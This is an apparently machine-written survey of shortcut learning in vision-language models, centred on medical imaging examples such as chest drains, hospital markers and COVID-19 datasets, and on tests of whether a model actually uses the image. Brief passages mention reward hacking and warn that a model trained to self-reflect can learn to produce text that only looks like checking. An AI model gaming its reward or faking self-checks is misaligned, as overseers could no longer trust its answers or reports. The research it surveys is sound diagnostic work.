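# Detecting and correcting shortcut learning in vision-language models

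## Shortcuts, vision-language models and self-reflection

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model bases its answers on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but is not evidence for it. A standard medical example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" were taken after this treatment, and the drain is often easier to see than the disease. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the errors of a model trained on such images and found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. These are the most important cases to catch, because a pneumothorax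 can kill if untreated but is usually benign once treated.

That model handled only images. Vision-language models (VLMs) process images and text together, either to match the two or to write text about the image. They can learn the same kind of shortcut, as well as others from language. VLMs that write text can also comment on their own answers, which suggests a remedy unavailable for the older systems. The model could be prompted or trained to detect that it has relied on the drain and then re-examine the image.

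### Cues, spurious correlations and shortcuts

A cue is any feature of the image or text that a model can use to predict the answer. The drain and the visible edge of the collapsed lung are both cues. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives two other examples, pen marks beside skin lesions and the patient's position in scans for COVID-19.

"Spurious correlation" is a harder term because statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it differently. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) explains that in statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal: it arose by chance, or a third variable drives both sides. For example, the tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon, so one predicts the other quite well even though neither causes the other. A spurious correlation in this sense can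 be stable and useful. Of the 287 machine-learning papers Bell and Wang reviewed, only 12 relied on a causal definition. Far more judged a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, holds on unseen data, resembles what a human would use, or does harm. The most common criterion was whether it holds on unseen data. Accordingly, "spurious correlation" here means a link between a cue and the answer that holds in the data at hand but not in general.

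However, "in general" needs a limit. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so anyone who calls one spurious should say where it ought to have held. For a pneumothorax detector, the obvious place is among patients who haven't been diagnosed yet. A chest drain shows that a doctor has already found something to treat, so it doesn't help with a patient who has just arrived.

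The drain is a consequence of the diagnosis. Other spurious correlations come from a confounder, a third factor that influences both the cue and the answer. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) gives a causal graph for this case. Suppose one hospital sees more pneumonia than others and its technicians also place a metal marker in a particular corner of the image. The marker then predicts pneumonia, although neither causes the other. At a new hospital the link may disappear, or it may reverse, as in Müller and Berens's diagram, so that the marker points to the wrong answer.

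The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) gives each example a class label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, writes the correlation between them as $\langle y, a \rangle$, and defines a group for every combination of their values. If the label is whether a lung is collapsed and the attribute is whether a drain is present, there are four groups. A model that answers "pneumothorax" whenever it detects a drain is right about collapsed lungs with a drain and normal lungs without one. It is wrong about the other two groups, but if those are small in the test data, these errors will hardly lower its average accuracy.

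A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation. Some authors use the word for the correlation itself, but a correlation can exist in the data without the model relying on it. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a pneumonia model responds to opacities in the lung and ignores the hospital's marker. An auditor tests the model on images from a hospital where the marker and pneumonia nearly always coincide, and finds that its positive answers correlate with the marker. Yet adding or removing the marker would not change the model's answers. Saying that a model has a shortcut is therefore a claim about how its answer would change if the cue changed, and a correlation between cue and answer is weak evidence for that claim.

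Shortcuts also differ in where the cue is. A visual shortcut uses a cue in the image, such as a drain, a marker or a scanner's characteristic noise. When a model takes a text-side shortcut, it hardly uses the image and relies on cues in the question, the answer options or general habits of language.

### What a shortcut is not

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped older observations from several fields under the name "shortcut learning". Machine-learning researchers had written about dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Psychologists who study animals call this unintended cue learning, and Geirhos and colleagues give the example of rats that appeared to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. In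 education, the counterpart is surface learning, where a student passes a multiple-choice exam by rote.

They define shortcuts by behaviour, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. They place shortcuts in a nested series of rules. Only some of all possible rules fit the training data. Some of these overfit, meaning that they fit peculiarities of the training examples and fail on new examples from the same source. Among the rules that do work on such new examples, the shortcuts are those that fail once the data change systematically. What remains is the solution that the designers intended.

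A toy problem from the same paper illustrates the difference. A network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, and in every training image the stars are at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network could sort them by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules work on new images made in the same way, so those images cannot show which rule it has learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes, they found that their network had learned to sort by position.

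An ordinary test on held-out data therefore reveals overfitting but not shortcuts. More data of the same kind is a reasonable remedy for overfitting, but it does not remove a shortcut if the new images repeat the same link between cue and label. Shortcut errors also differ from random errors, which no feature predicts. A model may, for example, misread two similar blurred images in opposite ways. Errors from a shortcut are systematic, so someone who knows the cue can predict which patients the model will get wrong.

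Shortcuts are hardest to distinguish from legitimate contextual clues, because good radiologists use a great deal of context. "Lung opacity" describes any area of increased density, while "consolidation" means that something has filled the airspaces, and according to *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), radiologists often use context to decide between such readings. In *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of clinicians' written reasoning about chest X-rays, clinicians explicitly referred to the clinical context in about half of the cases where the report supplied any. Known heart failure, for instance, is a legitimate clue because it makes an enlarged heart more likely in any hospital.

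Whether a human would use a cue does not determine whether it is a shortcut, since a radiologist also sees the drain and draws conclusions from it. It is better to ask whether the cue would still be predictive for the patients the model is meant to serve, and whether the model weighs it with other evidence or substitutes it for the finding. Some cases remain unclear. *CheXthought* notes that the stated reason for an X-ray frequently names or strongly implies the diagnosis. A doctor properly uses this as background, while a model that repeats the suspicion without examining the image is using a text-side shortcut, though it will give the same answer as the doctor for many patients.

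### Two kinds of vision-language model

Matching models descend from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that works as a position in a shared space. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$. Training raises $s_{ii}$, the similarity of the true pairs, and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ false ones, by minimising

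$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a learned number that sets how sharply the model separates similar from dissimilar pairs. The first term asks which text belongs to a given image, the second which image belongs to a given text. To classify a new image, a user embeds the candidate labels, say "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax", and picks the closer one. MedCLIP, a medical relative that Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, examine for the drain shortcut, draws on a medical vocabulary to decide which images and reports are alike, so that it can also learn from images and texts that do not come in pairs.

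Generative models write text. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of feature vectors, a small network called a projector maps these into the space in which a language model represents words, and the language model receives them as extra input tokens, as *CWCD* (2026) sets out. It then produces its output one token at a time, each depending on the image tokens, the question and the text so far:

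$$p(r \mid v, q)=\prod_{t} p(r_t \mid r_{<t}, v, q)$$

with $v$ for the projected image, $q$ for the question and $r$ for the response. *MedGPT-oss* (2026) is a medical model on this plan, with a CLIP image encoder, a two-layer projector and an openly available language model. Terminology varies: Janizek and colleagues keep "VLM" for matching models and call the generative ones large multimodal models. Here VLM covers both.

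The two families are closely related because builders of generative models commonly take the image encoder from a matching model and discard its text encoder, as Jiang (2026) describes in *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models*. The generative model therefore inherits whatever the encoder learned to emphasise while matching images to captions.

### Where a shortcut can enter

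The image encoder is one place where shortcuts can arise. The matching objective favours any feature that helps match an image to the right text in the batch, including a chest drain if reports on collapsed lungs also mention it. The loss does not distinguish the drain, which is a treatment, from the lung's edge, which shows the disease. In a generative model, the language model receives the image only through the encoder and projector, so if these represent the drain strongly and the lung's edge weakly, its input is already biased towards the drain.

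The language model can introduce its own shortcuts. Each token in the formula above depends on the image, but the image may have almost no effect if the question and the preceding words already make one answer likely. Geirhos and colleagues describe an earlier, text-only case in which the language model BERT could pick the right line of argument more often than chance by detecting the word "not".

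Shortcuts can also come from the data used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a narrower task, usually on a much smaller set of examples. If most of the positive examples contain a drain, fine-tuning can strengthen the shortcut or create one that the original model didn't have. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* that broad pretraining carries a related risk, even without task labels. A model that has seen umbrellas mostly in the rain may answer "rainy" for a photograph with an umbrella and visible sunshine, even though the umbrella is a less reliable cue to the weather than the sunshine.

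Many recent models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for its output instead of showing it an output to copy. When answers can be checked, the model writes several responses to a question, a program rewards those that end in the right answer, and the update makes such responses more probable. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) discusses MedVLM-R1, a medical VLM trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. If the score covers only the final answer, a correct response that relied on the drain gets the same score as one that relied on the lung. Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking, where a system collects the reward without doing the task, as a form of shortcut learning. Their example is a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it could never lose.

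### In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same source as the training data, usually a random portion set aside before training. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data that differ from the training data in a stated way, such as how often a cue appears, the hospital or the type of scan. Only an OOD test can distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, and only if the difference affects the cue that the shortcut relies on.

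Some authors use the term "out-of-distribution" more loosely. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), which presents a family of medical models from Google, applies it to any dataset that was not used at any stage of development. ChestX-ray14 meets that definition, but it is also the collection in which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem. The drains in its images could help a model that had learned to rely on drains elsewhere, so a good score on these unfamiliar images would not show that the model had learned to recognise the disease.

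### Self-reflection, prompted and trained

A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the reasoning can change the answer. But the reasoning is still output from the same model, and a mention of the lung's edge does not prove that the model based its answer on the edge.

In self-reflection, a model inspects its own answer or reasoning and revises it if necessary. Prompted reflection does this through an instruction alone, without changing the model. A user might write, "List the features you relied on, say whether each is evidence of disease, and answer again." Yang and colleagues tried a related "spurious-aware" prompt that asks the model to describe possible spurious features in the image and then answer without relying on them. This prompt warns the model before it answers rather than asking it to review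 an answer, but it draws on the same ability.

In trained reflection, developers train the model further on examples of reasoning that include checks and corrections, or reward it when a revision turns a wrong answer into a right one, until it checks its own work without being asked. This has the same risk as the previous stage, since the model can learn to produce text that only looks like checking if such text tends to appear in rewarded answers.

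An external critic is a separate model or person that judges which cues the first model relies on, such as the radiologist who reviewed the errors in the pneumothorax study. External criticism differs from self-reflection mainly in the evidence available to the judge. The radiologist could compare hundreds of cases and notice what the misses had in common, whereas a model that reconsiders a single X-ray has only that image, processed by the same encoder, and its own earlier words. The model may well have learned that drains are a treatment and be able to say so when asked. To correct its answer, it must also connect that fact to what it has just done, and the encoder must have preserved the evidence from the lung.

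## How models learn misleading cues from medical images

Before a hospital takes an X-ray, a doctor has usually formed a suspicion and chosen a type of scan, and treatment may already have begun. These decisions leave traces in the image that correlate with the diagnosis because the doctor already had it in mind. Medical images therefore contain many cues that predict the label without showing the disease.

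### Where the cues come from

X-rays of treated patients can show the devices used to treat them, such as chest drains. ChestX-ray14, the public collection in which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem, contains 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. In their test set, 80% of the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) cases had a drain. The labels don't record which cases had one. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* points out that nobody verified them image by image. A report on a treated pneumothorax can therefore produce the same label as a report on a new one.

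The type of X-ray machine can also be a misleading cue. Staff use portable machines for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so a portable image suggests serious illness. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared portable X-rays from the inpatient wards and emergency department of Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. A network trained to tell the departments apart made no errors on 6,254 test images. The researchers noticed the inverted colours only later, when they inspected the images by hand.

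Differences between hospitals are larger still. Technicians put a metal token in the field of view to mark left and right, and its style and position vary by hospital. Disease rates also vary. Among the X-rays that Zech and colleagues collected, 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in a network of Indiana hospitals. Labelling probably accounts for some of this gap, since Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

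Finally, medical datasets are often small. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) name the field's two major challenges as the scarcity of well-annotated images and the mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the setting where it will be used. *Beyond high hopes*, a review of research from 2019 to 2021, adds that datasets often include too few images that show disease. A dataset with few diseased patients contains few exceptions that would contradict a misleading cue. Researchers short of diseased images also tend to collect them wherever they can, which may not be where the healthy images came from.

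### Why training favours the easier cue

A network adjusts its parameters to reduce its error on the training images, so whether it learns a cue depends on how much the cue reduces that error and how easily the network can compute it. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which networks relied on a simple spurious cue even though a more informative but more complex one was available. On an X-ray, a drain is a bright tube with sharp borders, whereas the edge of a collapsed lung can be a faint line. Zech and colleagues note that developers often shrink X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels to suit networks pretrained on photographs. This erases some of the findings that a radiologist would use, which can increase a model's reliance on other cues.

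An example with invented numbers shows how accurate a shortcut can be. Suppose the training data contain 500 images with a pneumothorax and 500 without, and a drain is visible in 400 of the positives and 25 of the negatives. A model that predicts a pneumothorax whenever a drain is visible classifies 400 positives and 475 negatives correctly, an accuracy of 87.5%. Its sensitivity, the share of positives it identifies, is 80%.

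The usual training loss for an image with label $y$ (1 for disease, 0 for none) and predicted probability $p$ is

$$\ell(p,y)=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

A network that ignores the image can do no better than predicting $p=0.5$ every time, for an average loss of 0.69. A network that has learned only about drains does best by predicting $400/425=0.94$ when there is a drain and $100/575=0.17$ when there isn't. This nearly halves the average loss, to 0.36, without using the lung.

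The positives with a drain, which make up four fifths of all positives in the training data, also now contribute very little to what the network learns next. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's raw score (the log-odds of $p$) is $p-y$, which is only $-0.06$ for these images. The network can still learn about lungs from the 100 positives without a drain, where its error is large, but these are also likely to include the subtler cases.

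### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Now suppose a new hospital uses the same rule on its patients, most of whom have not been treated. Of its 1,000 patients, 100 have a pneumothorax, and 10 of these have a drain. Of the 900 without a pneumothorax, 45 also have a drain, for example because they needed fluid drained from the chest.

| Group (invented numbers) | Training images | New hospital | Answer from the drain rule |
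|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 400 | 10 | Right |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 100 | 90 | Wrong |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 25 | 45 | Wrong |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 475 | 855 | Right |

The rule is right about 865 patients, so its accuracy is 86.5%, only one percentage point lower than before. But its sensitivity has fallen to 10%, and only 10 of its 55 alarms (18%) are correct. Accuracy stays high because most patients have neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. A program that answered "no pneumothorax" for everyone would be 90% accurate.

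Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by combining answer and cue. For the drain rule it is 0% at both hospitals, so the developers could have found the problem at the first hospital before they used the model elsewhere. A second invented model bases its answers on the lung and is right about 80% of the images in every group. Choosing by average accuracy would favor the drain rule at both hospitals, even though the second model would catch 80 of the new hospital's 100 collapsed lungs and the drain rule would catch only 10.

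The measure requires someone to record the cue for every test image, so the cue must be known in advance. The result is also noisy when groups are small. With 25 images in a group, a single error changes its accuracy by four percentage points. Still, some developers use the measure as a training target as well as a test. Müller and Berens describe a family of methods that minimise the error of the worst group instead of the average error.

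### Hidden groups and missing groups

On real data, networks combine cues, so group differences are less extreme than in the invented example. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a publicly available network that other researchers had trained on ChestX-ray14. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with published results, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because four fifths of the positive cases had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated.

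This gap does not by itself prove that the network used the drains. Doctors may be more likely to drain large collapses, which are easier to see, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest more accurate labels as another possible reason for the higher score. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence by showing that a model's confidence that an image showed a pneumothorax was consistently higher when there was a drain, in both sexes and whether the image was labelled positive or negative. If drains only accompanied the more obvious collapses, they should not raise the model's confidence in patients without a collapse. Some of the negative labels could be wrong, though, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment in which only the drain changes.

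Some photographs in the ISIC archive, a widely used collection of skin images, show coloured patches beside the lesion that are used for colour calibration. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. They trained a standard network on these images, then pasted patches into 361 malignant test images, taking care not to cover the lesion. Sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191. It did not fall sharply when they filled the same areas with artificial skin instead, so the patches themselves were responsible.

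The network also used cues other than the patches. After Nauta and colleagues replaced the patches in benign images with artificial skin, it still classified 78.8% of them correctly, down from 99.9%. But the patches had inflated its test results. Its specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly called benign, was 0.750 on the full test set and 0.537 on images without patches.

The skin data also show a limit of worst-group accuracy, which cannot reveal failures in a group with no test images. The network failed most dangerously on malignant lesions with a patch, but the original data contained none, so Nauta and colleagues had to create these images artificially. They later retrained the network on images without patches, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

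### Hospitals with different disease rates

A cue can also be spread across the whole image. Zech and colleagues studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the NIH and Indiana. They trained a network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Zech and colleagues ranked the Mount Sinai and NIH patients by hospital alone, without using the images, and obtained an AUC of 0.861. Most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the other images from the NIH, so this ranking usually placed a patient with pneumonia above one without. Knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients within a single hospital, and there the network scored 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). Its score in Indiana was no worse than these. It seems that the network recognised pneumonia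 about as well in Indiana as elsewhere, and that its score of 0.931 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH patients was misleading.

A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH test images. The metal tokens were especially informative, but covering them up would not have removed the cue. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

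To test whether the pneumonia network used this information, the researchers assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC, new images from the same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
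| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the disease, the network did better on images from familiar hospitals, and the gap between those results and its Indiana results was larger. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia; the 95% confidence interval for the 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Still, the gap is statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets and absent from the balanced one. Using newer methods and different cues, Müller and Berens also found that reliance on a shortcut depended on how strongly the cue was linked to the answer in training.

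### Diseased and healthy images from separate sources

The link between source and disease became nearly perfect early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers had very few images of the new disease, so they took them from whatever sources existed and added healthy images from older collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind by combining 408 COVID-19 X-rays from figures in scientific publications and other online sources with the 112,120 images of ChestX-ray14. Any systematic difference between the two sources would distinguish patients with COVID-19 from those without it.

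Networks trained on this dataset did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of their performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. To check other explanations, DeGrave and colleagues tested simpler networks, which had the same problem. The problem also remained when they counted as positive only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so mismatched labels are an unlikely cause.

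They also swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative image. The model's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This test used only one pair of images, but the changes were far too large for a feature unrelated to the lungs.

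A second dataset seemed safer because its positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on it also failed on outside data. The negatives came from a single hospital and an earlier period, while the positives came from several hospitals. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, compared two other training sets:

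- COVIDx, an open collection. A network trained on it scored a perfect AUC of 1.00 on its own test images and between 0.57 and 0.61 on three outside collections.
- X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and the same months. A network trained on these scored 0.78 on its own test images and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the same outside collections.

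Zhang and colleagues traced part of the COVIDx problem to sharpness and contrast. They took 46,894 normal X-rays, altered the sharpness of a random half and trained a network to tell the halves apart, so that it could learn nothing about disease. The network still separated patients with COVID-19 from those without it in COVIDx, with an AUC of 0.84. A version trained on contrast reached 0.81. Both stayed close to chance on the three outside collections. Sharpness and contrast are harder to remove than a marker because signs of disease are themselves patterns of contrast.

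Testing at another hospital does not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that some differences in patient positioning were common to both of their datasets, so a network could use them and still do well on outside images. Chest drains may be the clearest example of a shared shortcut, since hospitals everywhere use them to treat pneumothorax. Zech and colleagues warn that models that exploit common medical practice may generalise well but be of little clinical use.

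### Whether training on text protects a model

All of these networks learned only from images and labels. A label such as "pneumothorax" gives very little information about the image, whereas a radiology report describes it in some detail. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) therefore suspected that training a model to match images to reports might lead it to ignore visual cues that the reports never mention.

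Palepu and Beam assigned a symbol to each of five chest findings and added symbols to 90% of their training X-rays. In nine out of ten of these images, the symbols matched the patient's findings. In the rest, they marked the findings that the patient did not have. One network learned from the images and labels, and another, built like CLIP, learned to match the images to their reports. Palepu and Beam then fine-tuned both networks on roughly 2,200 X-rays without symbols and tested them on 234 images that three radiologists had labelled. In one version of the test, each symbol appeared only on images without its finding.

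| Model trained on images with symbols | AUC, no symbols | AUC, symbols on diseased images | AUC, symbols on healthy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only, before fine-tuning | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| CLIP-style, before fine-tuning | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Image-only, after fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP-style, after fine-tuning | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

An AUC near zero means that the model ranks almost every pair of patients in the wrong order. After fine-tuning, the CLIP-style model was clearly more robust than the image-only one, and Palepu and Beam conclude that text reduces reliance on shortcuts, though they don't consider it a complete solution. Before fine-tuning, however, the CLIP-style model scored 0.165 with the reversed symbols (second row), so it was also relying mostly on them.

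The matching objective rewards the model for detecting the symbols, even though no report mentions them. The symbol for fluid around the lungs appears mainly on X-rays whose reports describe fluid, so detecting it helps the model pick the right report. Any cue that predicts something described in the text can help with matching in this way.

The CLIP-style model's better result after fine-tuning may also be partly due to the procedure. The image-only network began fine-tuning with a classification layer already trained on the symbols, while the CLIP-style model received a new layer that was trained only on images without them. Without a test in which both models get a new layer, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the text.

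Stojnić and colleagues (August 2026) studied cues that people cannot see. Cameras and image-processing software leave faint traces in the pixels that can correlate with a photograph's subject. In a large collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The researchers drew three training sets of 6.4 million images from this collection, with a strong, natural or weak link between camera settings and caption topic, and trained encoders on each with CLIP's matching objective. The stronger the link, the more the camera traces interfered with recognising what was in the picture.

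So captions can teach a shortcut much as labels do. Stojnić and colleagues examined widely used encoders and found that those trained to match images and text were among the most sensitive to these traces. Encoders from the DINO family, which learn from images without labels or captions, were less sensitive. The two studies are compatible if detailed text weakens a shortcut without preventing it, but neither is evidence that learning from text makes a VLM safe from visual shortcuts. Stojnić and colleagues used everyday photographs, so the size of the effect in X-rays is unknown, though the work on hospital identity, sharpness and contrast shows that X-rays contain similar traces.

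### Encoding a cue and using it

A model encodes a cue if the cue can be recovered from its internal representation, and uses the cue if its answer depends on it. Stojnić and colleagues measured encoding and use separately. To measure encoding, they froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output to predict properties such as the camera or the JPEG compression setting, a technique called probing.

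For use, they classified each test image by its nearest neighbours among the encoder's representations, under two conditions. In the first, images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all others had a different one. In the second, they reversed this. The measure is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\Delta=\left|A_{\text{same compression, right class}}-A_{\text{same compression, wrong class}}\right|$$

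If compression plays no part in the classification, $\Delta$ is zero, however well the linear classifier can read the compression setting.

The two measures did not always agree. A stronger link between captions and camera settings consistently increased the interference, but its effect on how well the classifier could predict the settings was less clear. Comparing layers within the networks suggests one way a network can encode a cue without relying on it. In a network trained on ordinary labelled photographs, information about compression built up in the early layers and then declined in the deeper ones. When the researchers tied compression strongly to the labels, the information kept increasing through to the last layers because it now helped the network predict the labels.

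The same distinction applies to the older medical studies. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify hospitals from X-rays, which proves only that the X-rays contain that information. Their evidence that the pneumonia network used it comes from the experiment in which they varied the disease rates.

In a generative VLM, the language model may use or ignore a cue that the image encoder has recorded. Removing every such cue from the encoder would not make sense, because a model that writes radiology reports has to detect the drain in order to mention it. Detecting the drain is harmless as long as the drain does not affect the model's answer about the lung.

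## When a medical model answers without using the image

A model with a text-side shortcut takes its answer from the text, so the answer often stays the same even if someone replaces the whole X-ray. For example, if most training questions that mention pneumothorax have the answer "yes", a model can learn to answer "yes" to that wording. A model that relies on a chest drain still needs the X-ray, and its answer may change if someone edits the drain out. The two failures need different remedies. Removing drains from the training images doesn't help a model that hardly uses the images, and making a model depend more on the image doesn't stop it from relying on the drain.

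### Why a correct answer or a fluent description proves little

A benchmark gives the same credit for a correct guess from the wording as for a correct reading of the image. VLMs also describe what an image supposedly shows, but the description doesn't prove that the model used the image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) asked a model whether the liver was normal, first with an abdominal CT scan and then with a chest X-ray in its place. Given the X-ray, the model wrote that a chest X-ray doesn't give a detailed view of the liver, then described the liver as normal in size and shape and concluded that it was normal.

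Radiology reports describe normal livers in much the same words, so a language model can reproduce that wording from its training data without using the image. Even when a model describes the image accurately, its answer may not depend on that description. To find out whether an answer depends on the image, a tester has to change the image and ask the question again.

### Three measures of image use

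Zafar and colleagues put the same 400 questions to each model three times: with the real image, with a uniform grey image, and with a random image from the same benchmark, which they call "shuffled". The questions came in equal numbers from four benchmarks. PathVQA uses mainly microscope images, PMC-VQA a wide mix of medical images, and SLAKE and VQA-RAD radiology scans. If $\text{Acc}$ is accuracy and $a$ is the model's answer, the three measures are

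$$\text{Visual reliance score}=\text{Acc}_{\text{real}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{shuffled}}$$

$$\text{Blank drop}=\text{Acc}_{\text{real}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{blank}}$$

$$\text{Image sensitivity}=P(a_{\text{real}}\neq a_{\text{shuffled}})$$

The visual reliance score and the blank drop measure how much accuracy the right image adds. Image sensitivity is the share of all answers that change, whether right or wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right with the real images and 50 right with shuffled ones. Its visual reliance score is 0.10. Its image sensitivity could be 10%, if 10 right answers became wrong and nothing else changed, or 50%, if 30 right answers became wrong and 20 wrong ones became right.

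None of these measures has an obvious passing mark. A perfect reader would give the same answer about two normal livers, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the image, although Zafar and colleagues sometimes write as if it did. The blank drop has a different weakness. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that when the VLMs that normally used the image received noise or an unrelated photograph, they answered "no" to every question about whether a finding was present, so their accuracy without an X-ray depended only on how many of the correct answers were "no". The measures are more useful for comparing models on the same questions.

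### Accuracy and image use under reinforcement learning

Zafar and colleagues compared the base version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose VLM, with two versions that other researchers had trained using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The text-trained version was trained on about 23,000 medical questions without images, and the image-trained version on questions with images from PMC-VQA. Each cell below gives values for the base, text-trained and image-trained models, in that order.

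| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Visual reliance score | Blank drop | Image sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 62 / 56 / 60 | 0.00 / −0.09 / 0.04 | 0.14 / 0.04 / 0.12 | 42 / 46 / 32 |
| PMC-VQA | 50 / 44 / 57 | 0.25 / 0.19 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.14 / 0.09 | 63 / 65 / 55 |
| SLAKE | 60 / 62 / 55 | 0.17 / 0.18 / 0.06 | 0.07 / 0.16 / 0.10 | 45 / 47 / 43 |
| VQA-RAD | 54 / 63 / 63 | 0.09 / 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.10 / 0.12 / 0.19 | 43 / 42 / 29 |
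| All four | 56.5 / 56.2 / 58.8 | 0.127 / 0.105 / 0.100 | 0.130 / 0.115 / 0.125 | 48.2 / 50.0 / 39.8 |

Overall, the image-trained model was slightly more accurate than the base model but changed its answer less often when the image changed. This pattern was clearest on PMC-VQA, where accuracy rose by seven points and all three measures of image use fell. On VQA-RAD, accuracy also rose and image sensitivity fell sharply, but the other two measures rose. On PathVQA and SLAKE, both accuracy and image sensitivity fell.

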